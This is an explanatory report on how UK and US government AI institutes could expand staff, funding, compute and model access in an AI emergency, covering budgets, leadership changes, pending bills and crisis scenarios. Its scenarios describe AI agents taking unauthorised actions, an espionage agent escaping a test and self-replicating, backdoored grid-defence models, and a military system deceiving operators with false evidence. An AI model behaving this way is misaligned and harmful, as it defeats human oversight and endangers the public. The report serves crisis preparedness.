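# How small government AI institutes could expand their technical capacity in a crisis

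## What government AI institutes do and what surge capacity means

Government AI institutes are small public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise ministers and officials on what those models can do. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They hold much of their governments' civilian expertise on the most capable models, which come from a handful of companies known as frontier developers. If such a model played a part in a serious attack or accident, ministers would turn to these institutes, and the work could quickly outgrow the permanent staff. Surge capacity is the extra skilled people, money and computing that an organisation can put to work within days or weeks.

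### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it says on its website that its purpose is to understand the risks of advanced AI well enough that governments can keep the public safe. Its technical staff come from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and many of its policy staff come from Downing Street and the national security services.

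Most of the daily work is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Staff test leading models before and after release to measure how much they help with a cyberattack, how well their safeguards hold against misuse, and whether they can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Other staff build the tests and the software for running them, such as Inspect, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away to outside researchers. In a comparison of hacking ability featured on AISI's home page, recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

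The institute also advises ministers directly. At the end of November 2026 its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The next day Burnham read passages aloud to MPs, in an exchange that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also has a standing channel to government through its Vice-Chair, Jade Leung, who is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

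AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, regard this dependence as a threat to AISI's whole way of working.

### The US centre

The Biden administration created CAISSI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate that the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) notes leaned further towards national security and foreign AI. It took its present name in autumn 2026, following a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). American official documents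 have since used "SI" where others write "AI".

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's official duties, starting with guidelines and voluntary standards for industry. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors, works with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, and represents American interests abroad.

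Day to day, this means attacking AI agents to find weak points, checking whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and writing memos comparing American and foreign models. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen separate tasks. The centre has no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the head of NIST is also acting director, and that two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This complicates crisis planning because it is unclear who would receive the centre's findings first and who could order it to expand.

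Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

### Research bodies in an emergency

In a normal evaluation, staff have time to work carefully. A developer gives them access to a model some weeks before release, or a foreign company publishes one, and they run their tests and write up the results. Scores alone can mislead, and IFP points out that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether the model solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

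In a crisis, the same people would have to answer different questions, such as what a system is doing now, whether anyone can stop it, and whether the developer's account of events is correct. Ministers would have to act on partial answers, perhaps several times in a day. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) keeps running at night and over weekends, so the people tracking it would have to work in shifts.

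Institutes could face many kinds of emergency, each needing a different mix of specialists. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISSI wrote with the two federal security agencies, covers "control incidents", in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. Examples include making unauthorised payments and interfering with physical machinery. People can also cause emergencies by deliberately misusing a model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an American think-tank study, describes seven plausible crises, including AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, the design of biological agents, and military system failures that set off an unintended escalation.

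*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on China's planning, sets out four phases: prevent, warn, respond and recover. AISI's and CAISSI's experience is in prevention and warning, which include testing models before release. Plans for the response phase are at an early stage in both countries. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the government conceded that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents it is designed to handle. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were still working out how to respond to one.

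American planning has so far produced mostly guidance. The AI Action Plan asked NIST, including CAISSI, to help bring AI into the standards and technical equipment of incident response teams, such as their "fly-away kits". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop that May, proposed starting with updated advice on attacks against AI systems and recommendations on misuse and malfunction. The October guidance lists ten voluntary practices for companies, including notifying the government. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. CAISSI's official duties do not give it its own response team.

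Technical skill alone would not be enough. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by someone with five years in humanitarian emergency response, treats institutional questions as the hard part: who declares the emergency, who speaks to the public, and who keeps governments in touch when normal lines of communication fail. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for working out comprehensive response protocols in advance. An institute that brings in experts before these questions are answered will leave them waiting for instructions.

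### What surge capacity consists of

The term "surge capacity" is used mostly in emergency medicine. Adams's nursing journal article, *Exploring the Concept of Surge Capacity*, ties it to a massive influx of patients that disrupts a hospital's daily operations. Planners divide it into four elements, the "four S's", which ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's preparedness information service, lists as space, staff, stuff and systems. Space is room to treat people, staff are the workers, and stuff is their supplies. Systems are the arrangements within and between hospitals that make the other three usable, such as moving patients to wherever there are free beds.

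The same division applies to an AI institute, but the relative importance of the categories changes. The most visible need is for staff who can probe a model, read the logs of what it did, and judge whether its advice on a subject such as a pathogen would work. Space matters least, apart from secure rooms for classified material.

Stuff includes compute and access to models, which an institute obtains in different ways. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to run or study AI models, and a government can buy or borrow it. A closed model, however, stays on its developer's servers, and more chips do not help an investigator who has no model to run on them. Even government agencies are not guaranteed access. According to IFP, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities,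 weeks after its release in spring 2026.

For a public body, "systems" largely means legal authority. Someone must have the power to appoint outsiders quickly, show them secret information, spend money without the usual competitive bidding, and obtain records from companies. AISI cannot compel access to models, and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so in a crisis both would have to rely on companies to provide records voluntarily.

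An institute therefore has four things to check: people, legal authority, model access and compute. The scarcest limits what the others can achieve. Hospitals face a similar problem. *Managing Surges in Demand* (2024), a study of five hospital systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, criticises earlier work for focusing on added resources, such as 25% more beds, and argues that coping with a surge depends on how a hospital uses its existing resources to meet the particular demands of that surge. This applies even more to AI institutes, because a crisis requires their evaluation teams to do work they seldom do, while hospital staff in a surge are still treating patients.

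### Larger, faster, or able to grow

Proposals to strengthen these institutes tend to conflate three aims. A larger institute has more staff permanently. A faster one has the same staff but shorter procedures. For example, its access agreements might already cover emergencies, or its director might be able to commit money without waiting for the department. An institute with surge capacity grows for a few weeks or months and then returns to its usual size.

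An institute can have any one of these without the others. A large institute with slow procedures may still take months to bring in one virologist, and a quick one may answer the first call within an hour but have an exhausted staff by the fourth day. IFP's proposals for CAISI show how easily permanent growth can be confused with surge capacity. IFP wants a permanent budget several times the present one, and suggests a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses as a source of "surge capacity". It would use that money mainly to speed up the centre's build-out and to keep it funded until Congress votes more. Those uses are reasonable, but they support permanent growth and would not provide extra staff in the second week of an emergency.

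### The case for relying on surge, and its limit

The simplest argument for surge capacity is cost. IFP estimates that one technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year in full, so keeping fifty on the payroll in case of a crisis would cost about $17.5 million a year, more than CAISSI's current budget. Few legislatures would pay that for staff who might wait years for one.

The second argument is that people outside government may have knowledge it lacks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy finds that most relevant expertise lies outside the federal government, in industry, universities, federally funded research centres, nonprofits and among independent researchers. Developers also keep much of what they know about their newest models secret, for competitive reasons. An engineer who works on those models has knowledge that a civil servant who left the industry three years ago may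 lack. Borrowing such people for a month brings in current knowledge, but also their employers' interests.

Surge capacity also offers flexibility. No institute of realistic size can employ a full team for each of the seven or more kinds of crisis it might face, but it can know whom to call.

The usual reply is that a body too small to direct newcomers cannot absorb them. Each newcomer needs a computer account, a briefing, a task, and someone to check the result, all of which takes up the permanent staff's time when they have least to spare. Suppose, for illustration, that each newcomer takes up two hours of permanent staff time a day in the first week. A core team of twenty people working ten-hour days has 200 hours a day. Fifty newcomers would use up half of those hours and a hundred would use up all of them, leaving the permanent staff, who know the institute's tools, no time to use them.

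There is little direct evidence for this reply. The closest is teaching material about hospitals. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *The 4 S's of Surge Capacity* warns that too many helpers can cause crowding and inefficiency, but the warning isn't based on measurements. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, though preparation can weaken it, because people who have already trained on the institute's systems need far less of anyone's time.

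Adding people late also doesn't help with some work. IFP describes tests for hidden backdoors as an open research problem, which people who have never worked together are unlikely to solve in a week. Institutes can keep running other tests for years once someone has built them. This suggests that permanent staff should build the tools and maintain relationships with developers, while temporary staff run tests, read logs and supply specialist knowledge.

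IFP is sceptical of temporary staffing and calls loans of personnel from other agencies and universities piecemeal and insufficient even for a pared-down CAISI. But it was judging those loans as a way to handle the centre's routine work, which is a poor use of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which favours surge capacity, also wants agencies to invest in their own recruiters and hiring teams. The two positions are fairly close, because a larger permanent staff can make use of more temporary staff, and below some size extra people are a burden.

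Planners must first count the staff, money and outside help they already have, then estimate the work a crisis would bring, because the surge must cover the difference. Next they turn to the standing investigation team, since newcomers will report to it. They then work out how to bring people in, through existing hiring and contract rules and through a reserve of experts whom the government vets and trains in advance. Conflict-of-interest rules determine whether an AI company's employee may take part at all. National laboratories and universities can lend people and machines. Emergency compute, help from partner institutes abroad, and AI tools that let the same staff do more need separate arrangements. Finally, planners compare the options and rehearse them early enough to fix whatever fails.

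## Counting the staff, money and outside help available now

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISSI has perhaps thirty people and a regular budget of $10 million. Other figures are quoted for both institutes, and some are several times larger. They differ mostly because they add up different years or different funds.

### AISI's budget and staff

The £66 million figure comes from the AI Security Institute's website, which gives it as funding per financial year. The page has no date, but it still lists Jade Leung as chief technology officer, so it probably predates her appointment as Vice-Chair.

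In May 2026 The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported a much larger sum, £360 million of government money, without naming the years it covers. At £66 million a year, that would last almost five and a half years, so it must be a multi-year total. The annual figure is the better starting point for a planner estimating what AISI could spend in an emergency.

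The newspaper also counted roughly 100 employees, but AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, which it describes as in line with AISI's ratio. At that ratio AISI would have at least 110 people, so the newspaper either rounded its figure or counted only technical staff.

Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. According to The New York Times, many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". The pay gap makes it harder to recruit permanent staff than to bring in temporary help during a crisis, because an engineer who comes for a month while still on their employer's payroll gives up very little.

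Small teams do much of the work. The reporter watched four people get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The same red team (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. So the current staff can examine one important model quickly, but nobody has shown that they could examine three at once while also briefing ministers.

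### Four figures for CAISSI's budget

The smallest figure is the appropriation, the money that Congress votes. For the 2026 fiscal year it was up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, the models it tests changed greatly.

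IFP's figure of about $15 million includes $5 million from a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government, lent the centre $10 million, split evenly between fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan was mostly for building evaluation tools and testing models, a narrower purpose than the centre's present mandate. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so unless the government has replaced the loan, the centre is back to its appropriation. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November is consistent with this, giving a figure of $10 million a year.

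The $27 million is a request in the president's fiscal 2027 budget, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. IFP points out that officials drew up the request before Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out.

The largest figure, $100 million a year, is an estimate of need from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill on the centre. He told a House hearing in July that the amount "truly needed" would turn out to be closer to that figure, FedScoop reported. A month earlier, he had conceded in committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre requires.

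The same confusion explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million. The two outlets therefore appear to agree about AISI's budget and differ only on whether to count the American loan.

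CAISI's headcount is less certain. Transformer says that AISI has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI has at most 30-odd if AISI has about 110. The budget suggests a similar number. Under IFP's cost assumptions, $15 million a year would support about 33 people, including their overheads, contracts and compute, and $10 million would support about 22. The centre could therefore lose a third of its capacity when the loan ends, without any announced cut.

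Figures from the EU and Canada give a sense of scale, although they date from the founding of each body. When the European Commission launched its AI Office in May 2024, it said the office would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Much of that staff is there to apply the EU's AI law and could not examine a misbehaving model. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than even CAISSI's small budget.

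| Body | Measure | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical staff | More than 100 | AI Security Institute, undated |
| AISI | Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | AI Security Institute, undated |
| AISI | Total over several years | £360 million | The New York Times, May 2026 |
| AISI | Top pay below senior leaders | £145,000 | The New York Times, May 2026 |
| CAISSI | Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | Transformer, summer 2026 |
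| CAISSI | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Roll Call, June 2026 |
| CAISSI | Appropriation plus loan, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | IFP, 2026 |
| CAISSI | Request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | IFP, 2026 |
| CAISSI | Directors lost in 2026 | Two; post still vacant in November | ABC News, November 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Planned staff, all roles | More than 140 | European Commission, May 2024 |
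| Canada's institute | Funding | C$50 million over five years | Canadian federal budget, April 2024 |

### What IFP's cost model includes

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI would cost if it did everything the Trump administration has asked of it. IFP took the tasks in the AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, estimated how many people each would need, and calculated the cost in two versions. It based the staffing levels on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations and on peer institutes such as AISI.

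The "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and track the main risks, with little time for industry or foreign partners. The "equipped" centre would cost $84 million and carry out every task. Of that, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring and running evaluations, $10.2 million to distributing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million to bringing expertise into government. The remaining $32 million would cover leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and compute.

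IFP calculates its figure of $350,000 per technical employee by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover NIST's other costs for each employee. That salary is the top step of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington in 2025. It nearly equals AISI's maximum of £145,000, so the two governments offer similar pay for this work. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more.

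The model then adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads. On that enlarged base it allows 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. In symbols, if P is the cost of all staff:

Total = P × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ 1.30 × P

$26 million would pay for about 57 people and $84 million for about 185. The $27 million request would pay for about 59, roughly double the present staff but well short of AISI's headcount.

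IFP's explanation doesn't fully account for its $84 million figure. Adding support staff to the $52 million at IFP's own ratios, and then applying the percentages, gives between $74 million and $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million is unexplained, which is perhaps why IFP writes "up to" $84 million.

IFP acknowledges several simplifications. It uses one salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers. It assumes that engineering work is heaviest early on, while staff are building the tests, and that the same people can then run them. It expects other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it leaves much of the research on hidden backdoors to people outside government.

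The model's omissions matter more for crisis planning. All the tasks it includes are routine, and none of its cost headings covers night shifts, standby fees or a sudden rise in compute. The limited version would also lack the capacity to bring AI-specific incident response into industry standards. Funding the $26 million centre would provide better evaluation but no spare staff for an emergency.

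IFP's estimate may be biased, because IFP is campaigning for a bigger budget and relied partly on talks with evaluators who might win some of the contracts. The cost per person looks sound, since it is based on published pay scales and NIST's own accounts, but the headcounts are judgements. AISI's $88 million is some evidence for the $84 million estimate, though weaker than it seems because IFP used AISI as a yardstick. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That figure is a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

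### Contractors, secondees and fellows in use today

None of the headcounts above separates employees from secondees (people lent by another employer) or contractors, but each institute's budget and the published descriptions of its work give a rough idea of how much it depends on outsiders.

AISI uses outside help mostly for research. It can award more than £15 million in grants, mainly to speed up work on making AI systems safer, and it collaborates with many external research teams. Its advisory board includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Inside government, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares results with the national security agencies.

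AISI's accounts suggest that it may spend more on outside help than its grants alone. If its staff cost as much per head as the Americans in IFP's figures, a hundred technical staff and 17 support workers, the most generous ratio, would cost about $41 million, less than half the budget. The rest must go on grants, contracts, compute and other costs, unless AISI has many more people than it advertises. Either would help in a surge, because AISI would have more resources than its advertised headcount suggests.

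Research grants are poorly suited to emergencies because they pay university teams to answer a question over months and don't normally oblige anyone to be on call. However, grant-holders already know AISI's questions and some of its staff, so they are obvious people to approach about a standby agreement.

NIST describes ways for outside experts to work with CAISI, but not how much help they provide. Its recruitment page offers guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. CAISI's careers page on the NIST site describes small teams of software engineers, research scientists, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts and measurement scientists, who work in person in Washington or downtown San Francisco. Some other arrangements may be more flexible about location.

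The same page limits employment to US citizens. That excludes foreign nationals at American universities and AI companies, who might be the best people to ask about a particular model. AISI has hired more widely, and an American leads its red team.

CAISSI will probably rely on other departments for chemical, biological and nuclear questions, as IFP assumes in its model. IFP also suggests that those departments could buy evaluation work from the centre, which would bring in money during the year without a vote in Congress. But the centre would have to do the work it was paid for, so the money would add little spare capacity.

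IFP's 10% allowance for contracts and grants gives some idea of how much outside help CAISSI could buy at short notice. If the centre divided its $10 million appropriation in the same proportions as IFP's model, it would have about $850,000 a year for outside specialists. At $350,000 per person per year, that would pay for fewer than two and a half people for a year, or 29 for one month, if the centre had spent none of it before the crisis. Commercial contractors would probably charge more.

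Demand for the same specialists is also rising. *The strongest AI bills yet*, the 4 December newsletter by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Most people who can audit a frontier model are also people an institute would want to call in, and many of them may be under contract to the developers by January.

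### CAISSI's leadership and reporting lines in 2026

Extra staff need someone to report to, but CAISI lost two directors in about three months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, a decision that people attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. But a Commerce official told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and sources said Burns was still being onboarded at the time (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

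His replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting head. AISI also had an interim director in May, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, but the temporary appointment does not seem to have interrupted the work there.

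CAISSI's public output shrank in the same months. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and an executive order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Sen. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISSI keep working alongside those agencies and publish as much as possible (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026).

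Outside experts learn an institute's methods by reading its reports. Because of the halt to publication, those who have not seen a report since the spring will need more explanation when they arrive to help in a crisis.

In early October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). About a week later, the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick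 had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre.

Supporters think the move would address a real weakness. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should sit closer to decision-makers. The Associated Press found others who thought this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The summer's events give the argument some support. CAISSI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration restricted their export, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical capabilities, yet Transformer found that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Leaders already in the building would find it easier to get results to the people deciding.

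Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the AI industry. They can point out that Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been co-managing the centre since about April when the administration halted publication in June. The promised benefits have not yet appeared, and the Associated Press still put the budget at $10 million in November.

Both readings can be right. The centre may be heard sooner, but the public, developers and foreign partners would have less reason to believe what it says. Lower credibility could slow a surge, because AISI or a university would want to know who will edit the findings before lending staff.

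Five officials now have some claim on the centre's time. Raman is its acting head, Lutnick runs the department, Kratsios and Cairncross supervise its senior staff, and Clayton coordinates policy across government. In the first hours of an emergency, any of them might ask the same thirty people for an answer. Three of those thirty will be at the White House, and if they can no longer supervise staff day to day, the centre will have fewer managers to direct newcomers.

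Potential recruits will have noticed all this, and the uncertainty began before 2026. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and concluded that the AI institute was effectively finished. The institute survived, but a specialist deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for CAISI still has to consider whether the post will exist in a year, which isn't a concern for somebody who comes for six weeks.

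### What pending bills would add

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Even the full amount would be less than the $27 million that the president's budget requested, enough for about 44 people on IFP's assumptions.

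The sum reflects a procedural limit more than any view of what the centre needs. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the committee from exceeding $20 million. Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also supported a higher amount, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, a provision that got less attention but could matter more in an emergency. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. If a surge depended on that hiring power, the cap could stop the centre from hiring even when it had the money and the candidates. Drafters could avoid this by exempting temporary appointments during a declared emergency.

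The bill would also commission a study on moving the centre out of NIST, and legislators have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as places it could move to. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. LawAI, a legal research group, noted that this was a discussion draft meant to draw comments. Trahan has since revised her proposals in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

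The SAFE AI Act would change the centre's work the most. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline in November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reporting, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the later draft the strongest of the three frontier AI bills now before Congress. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISSI could require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight of development.

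In a crisis, such powers would help more than a larger budget. Incident reports would give investigators records that companies now provide only voluntarily, and an evaluator already working inside a developer would know its systems and engineers. The rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would rely on independent auditors for testing. That would build expertise outside government, and CAISSI would have to draw on it from there.

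Neither the sponsors' statement nor the account by Hashim and colleagues gives a budget for the SAFE AI Act. If the centre put four evaluators in each of five companies, those twenty people would cost about $7 million at IFP's rate, or 70% of the present appropriation, and they would be tied to their posts if an emergency arose elsewhere. Without new money, the new duties would leave the centre with less spare capacity than it has today.

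Almost immediately after passing, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the government could order a company to stop while it still lacked the evaluators to judge whether the order was necessary or whether the company had obeyed. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

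## Estimating the expert work a crisis would need

Whether thirty people or a hundred are enough depends on how much work an emergency would bring and what kind. Planners can estimate this by describing a plausible crisis, listing the jobs experts would have to do in it, deciding which jobs must continue day and night, and working out how many people that takes. Published scenarios help with the early steps by naming the kinds of specialist a government would need, but planners have to supply the numbers.

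### From scenarios to specialists

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three emergencies. In the first, an AI system speeds up its own development until its makers lose control of it. In the second, a foreign power steals a powerful model's weights, the numerical files that make it work. In the third, people use a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

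For the loss of control, they suggested that in the first 48 hours the government should halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. They also proposed a hotline with trained staff, a permanent emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

The theft scenario shows that a grave crisis doesn't always need a large response team. Once copies of a model have spread, officials have few options, so Wasil and colleagues want most of the effort spent on preventing the theft.

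*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) matches possible crises to the specialists each would need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote it with the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA. The researchers asked people working in AI security to suggest crises. They kept those that were plausible within two to five years, would be the federal government's responsibility, and would need AI specialists as well as the usual responders. They did not estimate how likely each crisis was.

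Two of the seven scenarios concern defence. A company's model pieces together secret details of satellite coverage from public information, and a military warning system raises false alarms. In the two cybersecurity scenarios, software that protects the power grid contains a hidden backdoor, and an American AI espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself across networks. In the other three, hackers publish a stolen model with strong biological design skills, an attacker uses a commercial model to create a new pathogen, and a drug-discovery agent tries to have a toxic compound made and put into a reservoir.

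Each scenario comes with a list of two to six categories of specialist. Counting how often each category appears across the lists gives a rough order of priority.

| Category of specialist | Typical work in a crisis | Scenarios, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing what a model can do and tracing harmful behaviour to its cause | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why a model behaves as it does and how to contain it | 6 |
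| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watching a running model, rolling it back or shutting it down | 4 |
| Multi-agent safety | Diagnosing harmful interactions between AI agents | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Finding and removing backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated or sensitive data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking a model's security controls against standards | 1 |
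| Application-layer security | Stopping users from getting round a product's safeguards | 0 |
| Security engineering | Protecting model weights, data centres and access | 0 |

Evaluation, the main work of AISI and the US centre, appears in every scenario. Two categories of expertise appear in none, which is odd because the pathogen scenario begins with someone getting round a model's safeguards and the stolen-model scenario begins with a breach of a company's security. One of the two, security engineering, is listed only in the appendix and is not among the eight categories counted in the main text, so its absence from the scenarios may be an oversight. Planners should treat the scenarios' lists of expertise as a minimum.

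The lists also leave out everyone who isn't an AI specialist, such as virologists, power engineers and police. Interviewees told the Institute for Law & AI and its partners that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and another relevant field are exceedingly rare. Experts from two fields usually can't develop a shared technical language before a crisis ends. A staffing plan should therefore include at least one person who can translate between them, even if they are not the leading expert in either field.

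### The power grid and the warning system

The researchers worked out two of the scenarios in detail. In the first, a group of regional grid operators relies on an AI model to detect cyberattacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate without explanation, but the model reports no problems. A foreign power has just invaded a US ally, and investigators suspect that it hid a backdoor in the model. The operators can keep running a model that may be compromised, or switch it off and lose their best means of monitoring the grid during a possible attack.

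AI specialists would have at least seven jobs:

- reading the system's logs
- studying the model's decisions for signs of manipulation
- checking who built and supplied it
- writing tests that other infrastructure operators could use
- mapping the backdoor and what triggers it
- designing a manual override
- planning a replacement

Some of these could wait until morning, but not the logs or the override. The tests might create the most work, because every operator with a similar model would want to know whether its own model was safe. The US centre would be one of at least seven bodies on the federal task force, so some of its staff would probably spend their days coordinating with the others.

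In the military scenario, a classified system raises the threat level for two American task forces in the Indo-Pacific, although no other intelligence supports this. The system presents its assessments to senior decision-makers as though human analysts had checked them, and it gives false evidence when operators question it. Specialists eventually find that months of learning from live data have changed the model.

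Commanders would need advice within hours on whether to believe the alert, but finding the cause could take weeks. A planner would want a few people who could start immediately and a larger research team to follow. All of them would need clearance to see the system, since even a very good expert could contribute little without it.

Both scenarios call for the same six categories of specialist, although one is mainly a problem of infrastructure and the other of military command. This suggests that an institute can prepare one core group for several kinds of crisis and vary which outside experts join it.

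### How 2026 compared with the scenarios

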